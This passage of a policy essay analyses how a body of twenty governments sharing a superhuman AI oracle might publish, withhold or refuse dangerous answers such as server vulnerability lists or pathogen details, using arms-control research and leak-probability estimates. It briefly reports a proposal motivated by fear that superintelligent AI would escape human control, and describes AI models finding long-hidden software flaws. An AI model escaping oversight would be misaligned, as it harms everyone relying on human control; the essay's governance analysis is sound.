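Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. The physicist Rudolf Peierls published a calculation about chain reactions after wondering whether he should. In 1940 he and a colleague used it to show that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons, which persuaded the British government to look into building one. According to Holloway, two Soviet physicists used the same published paper to reach a similar conclusion on their own.

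This pattern is worrying for a shared record because the members would withhold one dangerous answer while publishing thousands of others from the same oracle, some of which would use the same ideas. A member's scientists could read the related entries and work out what was missing. The withheld passage of the vaccine answer would be especially easy to reconstruct, since the rest of the answer would be on the record.

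Gidney gives three more reasons to expect this kind of secrecy to fail. Announcing that you have a solution but will not share it attracts people to the problem. Few people work on quantum computing, and he thinks the publicity could easily increase the number working on one of its problems a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also helps people find it. He mentions George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Finally, the announcement shows criminals or governments whom to threaten. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

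The first two reasons match Bostrom's warnings about hiding an answer and about revealing that one exists. The third depends on who has the answer. An attacker has many people to threaten if twenty governments hold it, but nobody can reveal it if the oracle has refused everyone. The attacker could still try to force the oracle's operators to ask again, but that is much harder than threatening one physicist.

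His conclusion goes a little further than his evidence, because this secret was unusually easy to work out. Schrottenloher puts the improvement over the best earlier circuit at two to three times in both qubits and gates. In the discussion thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a specialist called the numbers "not so surprising" within days and guessed that they came from known kinds of optimisation. Schrottenloher might have found the circuits that summer even if Google had said nothing.

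A superhuman oracle's answers could be much further from what people already know. A hint from Google would not have helped physicists in 1930 design a quantum circuit. Outsiders find an answer sooner when they already have more of the necessary ideas. Members would struggle to judge how many of those ideas outsiders have, because they would be comparing an answer no human could have produced with whatever humans are about to produce.

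### How often others find the same flaw

Researchers have directly measured how often software flaws are rediscovered, though the best figures come from 2017. That year Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation published a study of about 200 secret flaws collected by a private group. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection in a year, and that a flaw and the attack that uses it last nearly seven years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, also in 2017, studied more than 4,000 flaws in browsers and other widely used software and estimated that somebody else finds 15% to 20% of them within a year.

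At RAND's rate, outsiders would take about twelve years to find half of the flaws on the oracle's list, and at the higher rates they would take three or four. The rates probably differ because the researchers counted different kinds of flaws. Attackers choose secret flaws that are hard to notice, while thousands of people examine popular browsers.

Each flaw on a list is a separate secret. If the list contains ten flaws, the chance that somebody finds at least one within a year is about 44% at RAND's rate and about 80% at a rate of 15%, using the leak formula with flaws in place of members. A bank that has not heard about the list is therefore likely to face an attack through one of the ten fairly soon, even if nobody steals the list.

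Both studies cover a period when people did most of the searching for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Flaws like these must have lowered the rates in the two earlier studies. A rival company with a model about as good would probably find many of the same flaws within weeks, because it could search the same programs in the same way.

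### How far behind other AI models are

If other AIs are the most likely to rediscover a withheld answer, how long it stays withheld depends on how far they trail the oracle. When the oracle refuses a question, a determined member or criminal can ask the best other AI they can get.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by an average of about three months on a general measure of ability. The gap could be larger in a specialised skill such as finding flaws. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that many other companies would soon have models like Mythos and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI described similar abilities in GPT-6 Astra in September, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

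Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, had language models propose circuits and a separate program check and score them. In seven of the eight tasks, the models found circuits that needed significantly fewer qubits and gates than the best known ones. In the eighth, they found a new design for modular inversion, the operation that took up most of the computation in earlier elliptic curve circuits. A company repeating Google's experiment today would have to expect this kind of competition as well as Schrottenloher's.

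This works so well because a computer can check each attempt immediately, as it can with a software attack. An AI that proposes a change to a pathogen has to wait for a laboratory test. Answers about biology may therefore stay withheld longer than answers about software, even if the AIs are equally good at both.

The oracle in our example answers questions better than any human, but we don't know how far ahead it is of the next best AI. If it is six months ahead, refusing to answer would delay most software answers by about six months. It might delay a very surprising answer for longer, because the rival AI's users would first have to think of the question. But if they can read the refused question in the record, they don't have to think of it themselves.

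### How much time secrecy buys, and when it helps

Secrecy usually fails, but it has lasted anywhere from a day, for Mythos Preview, to seventy years, for Seborer's identity. A reasonable guess is that answers as attractive as the ones in our examples would stay secret for a few months to a few years. Whether that delay is useful depends on how long the defenders need.

Software security has settled on short delays. Babbush and Neven describe the usual compromise, in which the finder tells the software's maker, waits for a fix, and then publishes. Ryan describes a common practice of waiting another 30 days after the fix appears to give users time to install it. If banks can repair their servers in a month, the members need to keep the list secret only for that month. With twenty members and a 2% yearly chance of a leak from each, the formula gives about a 3% chance of a leak within the month.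 Even if the true rate is several times higher, the delay is probably worth having.

The two-month delay that Google got was nearly useless for elliptic curves. Babbush and Neven give 2029 as Google's target for moving to cryptography that quantum computers cannot break, and The Block reports that Ethereum aims to finish by December of that year. The delay was less than a twentieth of the time between Google's announcement and December 2029. Jieyi Long, who led the competition report, told The Block that the remedy "takes years and cannot be applied retroactively". But the failure did little harm, because nobody yet has a machine that could run the circuits. To matter, secrecy would have had to last until somebody built one, and no one at Google seems to have expected that.

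A delay also helps only if somebody uses it. The Americans had the only atomic bombs for four years, and in that time they proposed international control but reached no agreement. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the West did not take much advantage of its lead in other ways either. Without Soviet spies, the Americans might have had two more years, but nobody can tell whether that would have given negotiators time to succeed.

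The vaccine answer needs the longest delay. Suppose the members need five years to develop and stockpile a defence against the worse pathogen. If all twenty hold the dangerous passage and each has a 2% chance of leaking it each year, the chance that it stays secret for five years is about 13%. If the oracle refuses everyone, no member can leak the passage, and it stays secret until another AI or a capable laboratory finds the same thing.

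But then nobody knows what to defend against. The members could instead show the passage to a small team. If each of fifty people had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, it would have about a 95% chance of staying secret for five years. Mythos Preview suggests that 1 in 5,000 is too low, at least for anything connected to the internet. Fifty readers are still far safer than several thousand, but the members would have to decide which countries the fifty came from.

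## Whether visibility deters, and how much it must deter to outweigh the spread

Every answer in the shared record has nineteen more readers than a private reply would have. Supporters of publishing accept this because they expect *deterrence by visibility*, in which a member refrains from misusing an answer because the others would see it and could respond. A strong effect may make up for many leaks, but if the effect is weak, the members have given the list of server flaws to twenty governments and got little in return.

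Nobody has measured how much a shared open record deters, because nobody has kept one. The closest evidence comes from arms control, where governments have argued for a century about how much to show each other.

### What would make a member hold back

The record has to be complete to deter misuse. If a member can question the oracle without leaving an entry, the record does not deter them, and the others cannot tell that member from an honest one.

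Somebody also has to notice the dangerous entries. If each of the twenty members asks a hundred questions a day, the record grows by 2,000 entries a day. At fifty entries per analyst, reading them all carefully would take forty analysts. A large state can afford that, but a small one may not be able to. A larger membership, which makes leaks more likely, also makes detection more likely. If each of the other nineteen members has a one-in-ten chance of spotting a particular dangerous entry, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 86%, by the same formula as for leaks. That figure is too high if all the governments screen entries with the same software, or if the asker spreads its enquiry over several months and a dozen innocent-looking questions.

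A member that notices has to be able to act in time. Daley (2026) discusses a similar problem in *Proving the Negative*, which imagines an agreement between the United States and China to monitor large AI training runs. If monitors detect a forbidden run only after somebody has trained the model and copied it, he writes, they have "information, not a warning". An entry about a worse pathogen would probably be a warning, since the asker would still need months or years in a laboratory. An entry that lists server flaws gives the other members a few days at most.

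Responding to an attack also requires knowing who did it. If somebody attacks the servers, all twenty readers of the list are suspects, so publishing the answer removes some of the deterrence that publishing the question created.

Finally, the oracle has to be the only good source of such answers. If a member's own AI can give the same answer a few months later, the record deters only members who are unwilling to wait.

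Members could never be certain that all of this held, so they would have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not estimates by seismic experts. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Members of an oracle body could easily reach the same deadlock over how many surprise visits to each other's computer centres would be enough.

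### Open enough to check, closed enough to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often avoid arms control because inspections would reveal too much. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it has no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect.

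The model has two states, a watcher and a builder, which divide something worth 1 between them in each period. The watcher can offer the builder a share or turn to a costly conflict, which might be a war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A builder that accepts the share can also pay to try to arm itself. If the builder succeeds, everybody knows at once, and it can demand a larger share from then on. If the builder fails, the watcher may or may not find out that it tried.

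Without an agreement, the builder keeps trying to arm, and the watcher either puts up with it or fights. Both outcomes waste something. Under an agreement, the watcher gives the builder a larger share for as long as she does not catch him trying to arm. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal can work without any inspections if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The symbols have the following meanings:

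- δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one, and is less than 1.
- λ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the watcher detects a failed attempt with her own spies and satellites, without the builder's help.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states save between them by having a deal. A prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, and S is that total minus what the two would get if the deal collapsed.
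- W is what the builder could expect from a conflict once he had the new weapons.
- V is what the builder gets if the deal collapses.
- k is the cost of one attempt.

The left-hand side is what the builder risks by cheating, and the right-hand side is his temptation to cheat. The watcher can reward him with at most the surplus S. He loses that reward if he succeeds, because everybody then knows he cheated, or if he fails and the watcher catches him.

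Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole prize is worth 10. If the deal collapses, the two states fight, which leaves the watcher with 5.5 and the builder with 3.5 and destroys the remaining 1. An attempt to build new weapons reduces the builder's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. Success would raise the builder's prospects from 3.5 to 8. The temptation is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.5 − 0.1 = 0.71. The risk is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), where τ is the chance that the watcher catches a failed attempt from outside. The risk reaches 0.71 when τ is about 0.74, so the watcher must catch about three failed attempts in four. Otherwise, there is no deal unless the builder lets the watcher in.

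Letting the watcher inspect raises the chance of detection, but it may also improve her prospects in a conflict, and she might then prefer to break the deal and attack. Coe and Vaynman show that an open deal becomes impossible when the amounts the two sides could get by breaking it add up to more than the whole prize, because no division can then satisfy both. So the builder must show enough for the watcher to trust him, but not so much that he is no longer safe. If inspections reveal a great deal about his defences, earning her trust requires showing more than he safely can.

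They also prove that if inspections reveal nothing useful in a conflict, the two sides can always make a deal, even if the builder can arm quickly and the watcher can respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a builder who cheats leaves the watcher no worse off than she would have been without a deal. The result may not carry over to an oracle body, because the oracle produces dangerous answers that the body's members might never have faced without it.

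In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman add that, when there is no deal, the builder refuses inspections because openness would weaken him in a conflict. He is not trying to hide his weapons programme, since everybody already expects him to arm. Likewise, a government that objected to an open log of its questions might only want to hide a weakness, such as its old hospital computers.

### Three histories of inspection

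Iraq stopped its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the invasion of 2003. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein had good reason to do so, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. To prove that he had no weapons, he would have had to open the palaces he lived in and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war if he could have proved he had disarmed without endangering himself. This is a bold claim because it assumes that Washington would have been satisfied with disarmament and left him in power.

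Between the two world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but failed to limit their armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so countries could check on each other through spies and newspapers, without inspections. Limits on aircraft were harder to check, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so.

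The United States and the Soviet Union also preferred agreements that they could check from outside. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks about freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and that similar talks succeeded a few years later, because satellites had improved. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections, since those missiles travelled on mobile launchers. Washington at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final version allowed closer inspection of far fewer places. At one production plant, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without learning the details of the permitted ones.

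The researchers chose the three cases themselves, so the cases can't show how often this problem decides the outcome, even if the arms races in question account for nearly 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The missile treaty is the most persuasive case, because the same two states first failed to reach a deal over the same weapons and then reached one after they changed the inspections. But the Soviet leadership had also changed, and the new leaders had decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

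### Reading the entry is getting the weapon

An inspector can examine a missile without acquiring it, but a government acquires the list of server flaws by reading it. Publishing the oracle's answers as a way to monitor the oracle is therefore an extreme case of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Vaynman extended the argument in a later article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, about satellites, drones and other new monitoring tools. She distinguishes two kinds of exposure. In the first, an inspector might pick up extra information, and the states can design tools that collect less of it, as they did with the missile sensor. In the second, the information that proves compliance is itself the vulnerability, and she calls this trade-off "immutable". Her example is a treaty that reveals the locations of military bases and so gives the other side a list of targets. The dangerous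 passage in the vaccine answer is an exposure of the second kind if the members insist on reading it to see what the asker learned.

The record is easier than her example in one respect. The danger in Coe and Vaynman's model is that the watcher gains an advantage over the state it watches, whereas all twenty members would read the same entry. If every government became equally able to break into the others' servers, the balance between them might stay the same, but only if they were also equally able to protect themselves. A country with a few modern, centrally managed networks could repair them in a week, while one with thousands of old hospital computers might take a year. The second country would be worse off than before, even though it had the same access to the record.

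A question can also expose the member that asks it, which may drive members away from the record. Daley describes a cycle of this kind. A state that fears what others will infer from its data shares less. The others become less certain that it is complying and demand more access, which increases its fear. Stored data makes this worse, because the state also has to worry about what better AI systems will extract from it later. In an oracle body, a member worried about revealing its weaknesses might take its questions about servers to its own AI. The other nineteen would eventually notice that it had stopped asking about servers and demand to inspect that AI, and the member would refuse for much the same reason that Britain refused in the 1930s.

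Daley also thinks that rivals will want mutual warning only if none of them expects a brief lead to become permanent. A government that believed its own AI would soon permanently overtake the oracle would have little reason to keep submitting its questions.

None of this is a problem for the fertiliser catalyst, and it is less of a problem for answers that need large equipment. Coe and Vaynman say a ban on making bomb material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the plants are big, few and slow, while weapons work is small and looks like ordinary explosives testing. They also expect limits on warships to be easier to check than limits on cyber weapons. Visibility probably deters a good deal of misuse of a bomb design, because the others could look for a uranium plant, but rather little misuse of the list of server flaws.

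### What states do after they notice

So far we have assumed that members who see a violation will respond to it. But Carnegie and Carson found in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that governments sometimes help the violator hide it.

They describe two ways in which publicity can weaken a rule. In the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns many others are breaking the rule expects less disgrace from breaking it too. In the threat mechanism, a state that learns a dangerous neighbour has broken the rule may break it in self-defence. They conclude that a well-informed state that supports the rule should expose a violator that would then back down, or one that nobody would copy. It should keep quiet if the violator will not back down and others would follow.

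Carnegie and Carson used declassified American documents to test this on thirteen secret nuclear programmes active after about 1967. The United States hid what it knew about five of them, those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In all five cases, American officials thought that the country would not give up its programme and that its neighbours might respond with programmes of their own. The United States exposed the other eight, including Brazil's. Officials did not expect Brazil to give way either, but they exposed its programme because Argentina seemed unlikely to respond by building a bomb.

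By 1969, American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries such as India, Japan and Sweden would feel freer to build weapons themselves. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the matter quiet. *The New York Times* reported it the following year, but American officials hoped that enough doubt would remain.

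The documents are good evidence of what officials believed, but not of whether they were right. Nobody knows what Egypt would have done after an official announcement. Carnegie and Carson also admit that the Pakistani case has other possible explanations.

In an appendix, Carnegie and Carson compare a monitor that can hide violations with one that cannot, and a shared record is the second kind. This has an advantage, because states that know a monitor sometimes hides violations will suspect them even where there are none. But if one member asked for something terrible and refused to explain why, the other nineteen would all find out at once. A frightened neighbour in 1969 still needed years of work and a reactor, whereas a frightened member would already have the answer in the record. The pessimism mechanism might work more slowly. If five governments had asked how to get into foreign networks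 without consequence, the sixth would probably feel little embarrassment about asking.

Carnegie and Carson later found that secrecy can help catch violators. Their *Secrets in Global Governance* begins with the wars in Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, which gave Serbian leaders the chance to destroy the evidence. The United States withheld much of its intelligence until the war crimes tribunal created procedures to protect it, then handed over information that helped the tribunal indict several leaders, including Slobodan Milošević. The two researchers estimate that almost half of international organisations have some process for keeping sensitive information confidential.

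*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) uses data on the intelligence that states passed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world. The paper reports that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained stronger inspection powers during the 1990s, so it may be hard to say how much of the fall was due to better secrecy.

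This matters for an oracle body because keeping the record complete depends on reports that cannot go in it. Suppose one member's spies discover that another is running a hidden copy of the oracle. If they put the report in the record, the suspect will read it, move the machine and look for the spy. The body would need a private way to receive such reports. The IAEA's secrecy is only weak evidence that a body can withhold answers and keep its members' cooperation, because the agency kept quiet about how states had learned of cheating, which is very different from hiding a weapon design from its members.

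Private channels also have drawbacks. Carnegie and Carson point out that a state with good spies can influence whom the agency investigates by choosing what to pass on. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade changing the agency's inspection system without explaining the changes even to its member states. In an oracle body, the members with the best spies would have similar power over the rest.

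### Putting numbers on it

Comparing two policies for one dangerous answer shows how much deterrence publishing needs. Under the first, the oracle replies confidentially to the member that asked. Under the second, all twenty members can read the reply.

A confidential reply can cause harm in two ways. The asker may misuse the answer and take the other members by surprise. If *s* is the chance of this and *A* is the resulting harm, the expected harm from secret advantage is *s* × *A*. The answer may also leak. Let *L*₁ be the chance of a leak when one member holds the answer, *p* the chance that some outsider then tries to use it, *u* the uplift it gives that outsider, and *B* the harm if the outsider succeeds. The expected harm from the leak is *L*₁ × *p* × *u* × *B*.

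Publishing changes two of these quantities. Visibility deters a share *d* of the asker's misuse, so the harm from that source falls by *d* × *s* × *A*. But twenty members now hold the answer, and the chance of a leak rises from *L*₁ to *L*₂₀. Publishing is therefore better when

*d* × *s* × *A* > (*L*₂₀ − *L*₁) × *p* × *u* × *B*

The figures in this example are guesses, meant only to show how the comparison works. Suppose the asker has one chance in twenty of misusing the answer (*s* = 0.05) and visibility deters half of that misuse (*d* = 0.5). With a 2% yearly chance of a leak from each member, *L*₂₀ is 0.33 and *L*₁ is 0.02. Let *p* be 0.095, roughly its value if a leaked answer reaches a hundred groups and each has one chance in a thousand of trying to use it. Let *u* be 0.5, so that the answer raises an outsider's chance of success by fifty percentage points. That is far too high for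 an untrained thief and rather low for a good government laboratory.

The left-hand side is then 0.025 × *A* and the right-hand side is about 0.0147 × *B*, so publishing is better only if *B* is less than about 1.7 times *A*. If visibility deters only a tenth of the misuse (*d* = 0.1), *B* has to be less than about 0.34 times *A*. Publishing is then better only if an outsider's attack does less than about a third as much harm as a member's secret one.

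If the asker's misuse and the outsider's attack would be equally harmful, visibility has to prevent about 29% of the asker's misuse for publishing to break even. If the outsider's attack would be twice as harmful, visibility has to prevent 59%. Once the outsider's harm (*B*) is more than about 3.4 times the asker's (*A*), publishing is worse even if visibility prevents all of the asker's misuse.

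### The other nineteen readers

The comparison leaves out misuse by the nineteen members that did not ask, a serious omission because each has the full answer. Let *m* be the chance that a given one of them misuses it. Their victims have read the answer too and can prepare, so suppose that such an attack does half as much harm as a secret one. This adds 19 × *m* × *A*/2 to the right-hand side. The table gives the share of the asker's misuse that visibility must prevent for publishing to be the better choice, with the other figures as before.

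| Chance that each other member misuses the answer | *B* is half of *A* | *B* equals *A* | *B* is twice *A* | *B* is four times *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 29% | 59% | Publishing is always worse |
| 1 in 1,000 | 34% | 48% | 78% | Publishing is always worse |
| 1 in 500 | 53% | 67% | 97% | Publishing is always worse |

A chance of 1 in 500 is much lower than the asker's 1 in 20. If each of the other members were a tenth as likely as the asker to misuse the answer, visibility would have to prevent 95% of the asker's misuse, even without counting leaks. The asker may well be more dangerous than the other readers, but supporters of publishing have to believe that the asker is much more dangerous.

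The formula leaves out other effects that favour publishing. A confidential reply creates suspicion even if the asker never misuses it, and frightened governments sometimes act rashly. If each confidential reply added a one in a hundred chance of a needless conflict as harmful as *A*, the first result would improve from 1.7 to about 2.4. Publishing also lets members repair their servers and check the oracle's work.

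Outsiders might also get the answer some other way. In a draft chapter of their book, Carnegie and Carson observe that a state loses little by revealing a secret that is about to come out anyway. If outsiders had a 50% chance of rediscovering the answer within the year, the extra leaks would matter only half as much, and the limit on *B* would double from 1.7 to 3.4 times *A*. But if members could get the answer elsewhere too, *d* would be smaller, because an asker who feared the record could go there instead.

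### The example answers

Publishing the server flaws shortens the time in which a leak matters, because repairs can start at once. Suppose the members finish repairs within a month of publication, whereas a confidential list stays dangerous all year. Then *L*₂₀ is about 0.033 and *L*₁ is still 0.02. Even if nearly any thief could use the list (*u* = 0.9) and visibility deterred only a tenth of the asker's misuse, publishing would be better as long as *B* was less than about 4.5 times *A*. With so little deterrence, however, publishing is worse if each of the other members has more than about a 1 in 1,900 chance of using the list during that month.

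The vaccine answer stays dangerous for much longer. If the members need five years to develop a defence, *L*₂₀ rises to about 0.87 and *L*₁ to about 0.10. With the other figures unchanged, publishing the dangerous passage would be worse whenever *B* was more than about 1.4 times *A*, even if visibility deterred the asker completely. *B* is probably well above that limit, because a pathogen that escaped from an outsider's laboratory could kill people in every member state. If all the outsiders were untrained, *u* might be nearer 0.01, and the limit would be about seventy times *A*. But the people most likely to steal the answer work for non-member governments, which have trained virologists.

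Under the formula, publishing a bomb design seems better than withholding it, because *u* is low for most outsiders and *d* is high. But the formula leaves out the other nineteen readers, and this matters most for a bomb design. A member with a secret stock of bomb material could use the design, and would not have to ask for it if someone else already had.

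## Which answers could be withheld without recreating secret advantage

Besides confidential and published replies, a third policy is *refusal to everyone*, in which the oracle gives the answer to no member, including the one that asked. No member can then secretly exploit the answer, so refusal avoids the strongest objection to secrecy. But it also loses whatever good the answer would have done, so it suits only a few questions.

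### Who goes without the answer

Withholding an answer from the public creates a secret advantage if the asker still receives it, but not if the oracle refuses everyone. A compromise is possible when somebody can remove the danger. For example, the oracle could give a list of server flaws to the company that makes the software, and release it to everyone else after the company has had time to fix them.

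We can roughly estimate when refusal is the best policy by reusing the guesses from the earlier worked comparison. If a member's secret attack and an outsider's attack would each do 100 units of harm, publishing an answer does about 4 units of harm on average, before we count misuse by the other nineteen readers, and keeping it confidential does about 5. Refusal is then best for any answer whose honest uses are worth less than 4 units.

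Refusing to answer prevents secret advantage only if no copy of the answer exists. If a filter blocked an answer after the oracle wrote it, the text would still be on a computer, where technicians could read it. The oracle would therefore have to recognise a question it should refuse and stop before composing any of the answer.

The oracle would also have to refuse the question whatever the answer is. Suppose a member asks whether there is a cheap way to make material for bombs. If the oracle answers no when there is none and refuses when there is one, a refusal tells all twenty governments that a cheap way exists. Refusing all such questions hides this, but then the members never hear the reassuring "no" either.

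### Designs for mass-casualty weapons

A weapon design could be withheld with little loss, because it has hardly any honest use and refusing it protects people in non-member states as much as members. An asker that suspects a non-member of building the weapon would still lose a way to learn what to prepare for. The members could meet part of that need by publishing answers about treatment, shelters and detection, though a good answer about how to detect a hidden plant would also help a cheat learn what to hide.

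A bomb built from a 1945 design would still destroy a city, and the design would become more useful if fissile material became easier to get. But withholding an ordinary bomb design would protect very little, since the young physicists at Livermore produced a credible one from published work. Withholding matters most for things people could not work out for themselves, such as a cheap way to get the material or a kind of weapon nobody has thought of.

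The oracle should refuse these questions to everyone, without a time limit. If the members change their minds, they only have to ask again.

The rule would fail if anyone, member or not, had a good enough AI of their own. One oracle's refusal to answer cannot prevent that and only avoids adding to the danger.

### Methods for building stronger AI

If a member privately learned how to build a better AI than the oracle, it could build that AI at home and ask it anything, including every question the shared oracle refuses, and none of those questions would appear in the record. Publishing the method would avoid the secret advantage but would let twenty members do the same. Either way, the record would soon cover only the questions that members did not mind showing each other.

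Nobody seems to have discussed this for a shared oracle, but one proposal would restrict the same kind of knowledge among human researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid anyone to train an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

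Chips are fairly easy to track because they are expensive and specialised, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. But Scher and colleagues argue that limits on chips and training are not enough, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get more ability out of the same computing power. They would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They want to keep the ban narrow and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

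An oracle makes this worry more pressing, since one answer might contain years of algorithmic progress. A member could then obey every limit on chips and still build an AI far stronger than the limits were meant to allow.

Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligent AI would escape human control and cause human extinction, and they would presumably have forbidden the oracle itself. The members of our body have a different motive, but they can still use the point about algorithms, which doesn't depend on that fear.

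Refusing to answer may only delay the danger. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimated that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. If the oracle is far ahead of every other AI, the delay could be longer, because outsiders would have further to go. Unlike a software flaw, though, this danger has no natural end, because rivals who reach the same method later can still use it.

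The main drawback is that the oracle's owners will want to repair and improve it, and some of the answers they need for that are ones they have agreed to refuse. They can't simply allow questions about safety and forbid questions about ability. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, points out that research into making AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, which blurs the distinction. If the members let a joint team upgrade the oracle, the people on that team would still know the method afterwards.

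I would still put this class with the weapon designs, as one to refuse to everyone, and accept that the oracle will improve slowly.

### Science with good and harmful uses

Most scientific answers are like the one about the fertiliser catalyst, and the members should publish them. The difficult ones are like the vaccine answer. If the oracle refuses to give such an answer, it protects people whom the worse pathogen might harm, but it harms people who need the vaccine. The danger lasts until a defence exists, which may take years.

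Members could ask the oracle for a vaccine without the reasons behind it, since refusing every question about vaccines would be absurd. The oracle would publish the design and refuse the explanation to everyone. A human designer has to understand what the vaccine must withstand, but a factory can make a vaccine that nobody there understands, and doctors can test it in the usual trials.

This protects less than it seems to, because a good virologist could compare the new design with an ordinary one and infer part of what the oracle had left out. People may also distrust a vaccine that comes without an explanation, and reasonably so, since nobody could check the reasoning for mistakes.

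Some defences will need the explanation. In those cases the members could show it to a small, named team from several countries and set a date when they must review that decision. The team's governments might learn what it knows, so this brings back a little secret advantage. The botulinum toxin case suggests that access for a few competent laboratories is often enough, and that allowing none can be a serious mistake.

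This is the least satisfactory of the five classes. The best general rule is probably to publish the useful result, refuse the explanation, and rarely make exceptions.

### Answers that expose one member's weak points

Confidential replies do a lot of damage in other cases, but one is fairly harmless when a member asks where its own electricity grid would be easiest to break. The member can use the answer to repair the grid, and gains no power over anybody else. Publishing the answer in the record would show nineteen other governments where to strike.

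An answer about the asker's weaknesses can be withheld without recreating secret advantage only if it concerns the asker alone. If the asker's neighbours use the same switches, the asker has learned their weaknesses too, and the members should treat the answer as evidence of a flaw in the switches and send it to the manufacturer.

A member might also submit plans of a rival's grid and claim them as its own. The other members could not tell at the time, but they could require that the question and answer be opened to them on a fixed date, perhaps two years later. That would give an honest asker time to make its repairs and require a dishonest one to explain itself. If a member openly asks about someone else's grid, the oracle should refuse to answer, and the target should be able to see the question at once.

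Most of these dangers end once the asker fixes the weakness, but a few weaknesses take much longer to fix. Britain in the 1930s could not quickly refill its stocks of war material, and a rule that revealed such shortages after two years would drive members away. The oracle could keep the answer closed for longer in these cases, since a government that learns how poorly equipped it is gains no advantage over the other members. A way to track missile submarines belongs with the weapon designs, because it would probably work against every country that has such submarines.

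### Unpatched vulnerabilities

Keeping the list of server flaws secret while the software's makers fix them protects everyone who uses the software, but it also hurts some users, such as a bank that could have disconnected its affected machines if it had known. The danger mostly ends once users install the fixes, so the sensible policy is to give the list only to the makers for a limited time and then publish it.

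The members would have to be strict about who counts as a fixer. When Anthropic first gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, it required them to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened this rule in May and let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme excluded most bank supervisors. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* quotes US congressman Josh Gottheimer, who wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

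Gottheimer's objection is good when the holders are organisations that use the software rather than maintain it. A bank that finds a flaw in shared software can protect itself and leave its competitors exposed. The Pentagon was using Mythos at the same time to find flaws in American government systems. Defence ministries employ people to break into networks as well as protect them, so a government agency is a bad choice for fixing flaws even when it has real repairs to make.

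In the oracle's case, the list should go straight to the software's maintainers, without passing through any member's security service. The country that asked would get the repair at the same time as everyone else. Members would have less reason to ask, but a country that mainly wants safer banks would still get them.

### How Anthropic's public ledger works

The other members would want proof that the maintainers' list existed and that nobody had altered it before publication. Anthropic has built something close to what they would need. It uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, which it reports privately to the software's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running account of the results, including a ledger of *hash commitments*, which are short codes that let an author prove later what text they held without revealing it now.

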